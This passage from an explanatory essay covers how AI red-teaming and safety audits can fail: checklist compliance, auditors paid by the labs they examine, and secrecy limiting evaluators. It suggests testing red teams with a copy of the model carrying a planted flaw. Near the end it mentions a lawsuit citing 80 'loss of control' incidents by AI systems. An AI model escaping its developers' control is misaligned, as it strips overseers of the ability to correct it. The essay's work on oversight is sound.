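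### Checklists, fees and secrecy

A company can pass an audit by producing the right documents. If a rule requires only that red-teaming take place, a short, careless exercise will satisfy it. Bogen proposes defining in advance what would count as a rigorous demonstration, what would count as a superficial one, and what will happen if the audit finds a problem. An auditor could also give the red team a copy of the assistant with a planted flaw, without telling the team about it. Missing an easy flaw would show a problem with the team's work that no checklist would reveal.

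Auditors may also go easy on companies that pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that nobody with other significant commercial ties to a laboratory should evaluate it from inside. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

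METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts free access to models from the companies, and an evaluator that offends a company could lose that access. Outside funding cannot solve this while companies choose their own evaluators. An independent body that assigned auditors to companies, funded by a levy on the whole industry, would solve both problems, but companies would have to give up choosing their own auditors.

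Secrecy is the hardest risk to remove, because some of it protects the public or legitimate trade secrets. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which is a partial remedy. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions. Readers will then know roughly how much the missing information matters, without knowing what it is.

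Voluntary evaluators also cannot force a company to produce a document. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which none of the participating developers could block publication of the industry-wide findings, but METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Courts have more power to compel disclosure. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may bring out records that no evaluator was allowed to publish, but usually too late for the red team to use them.
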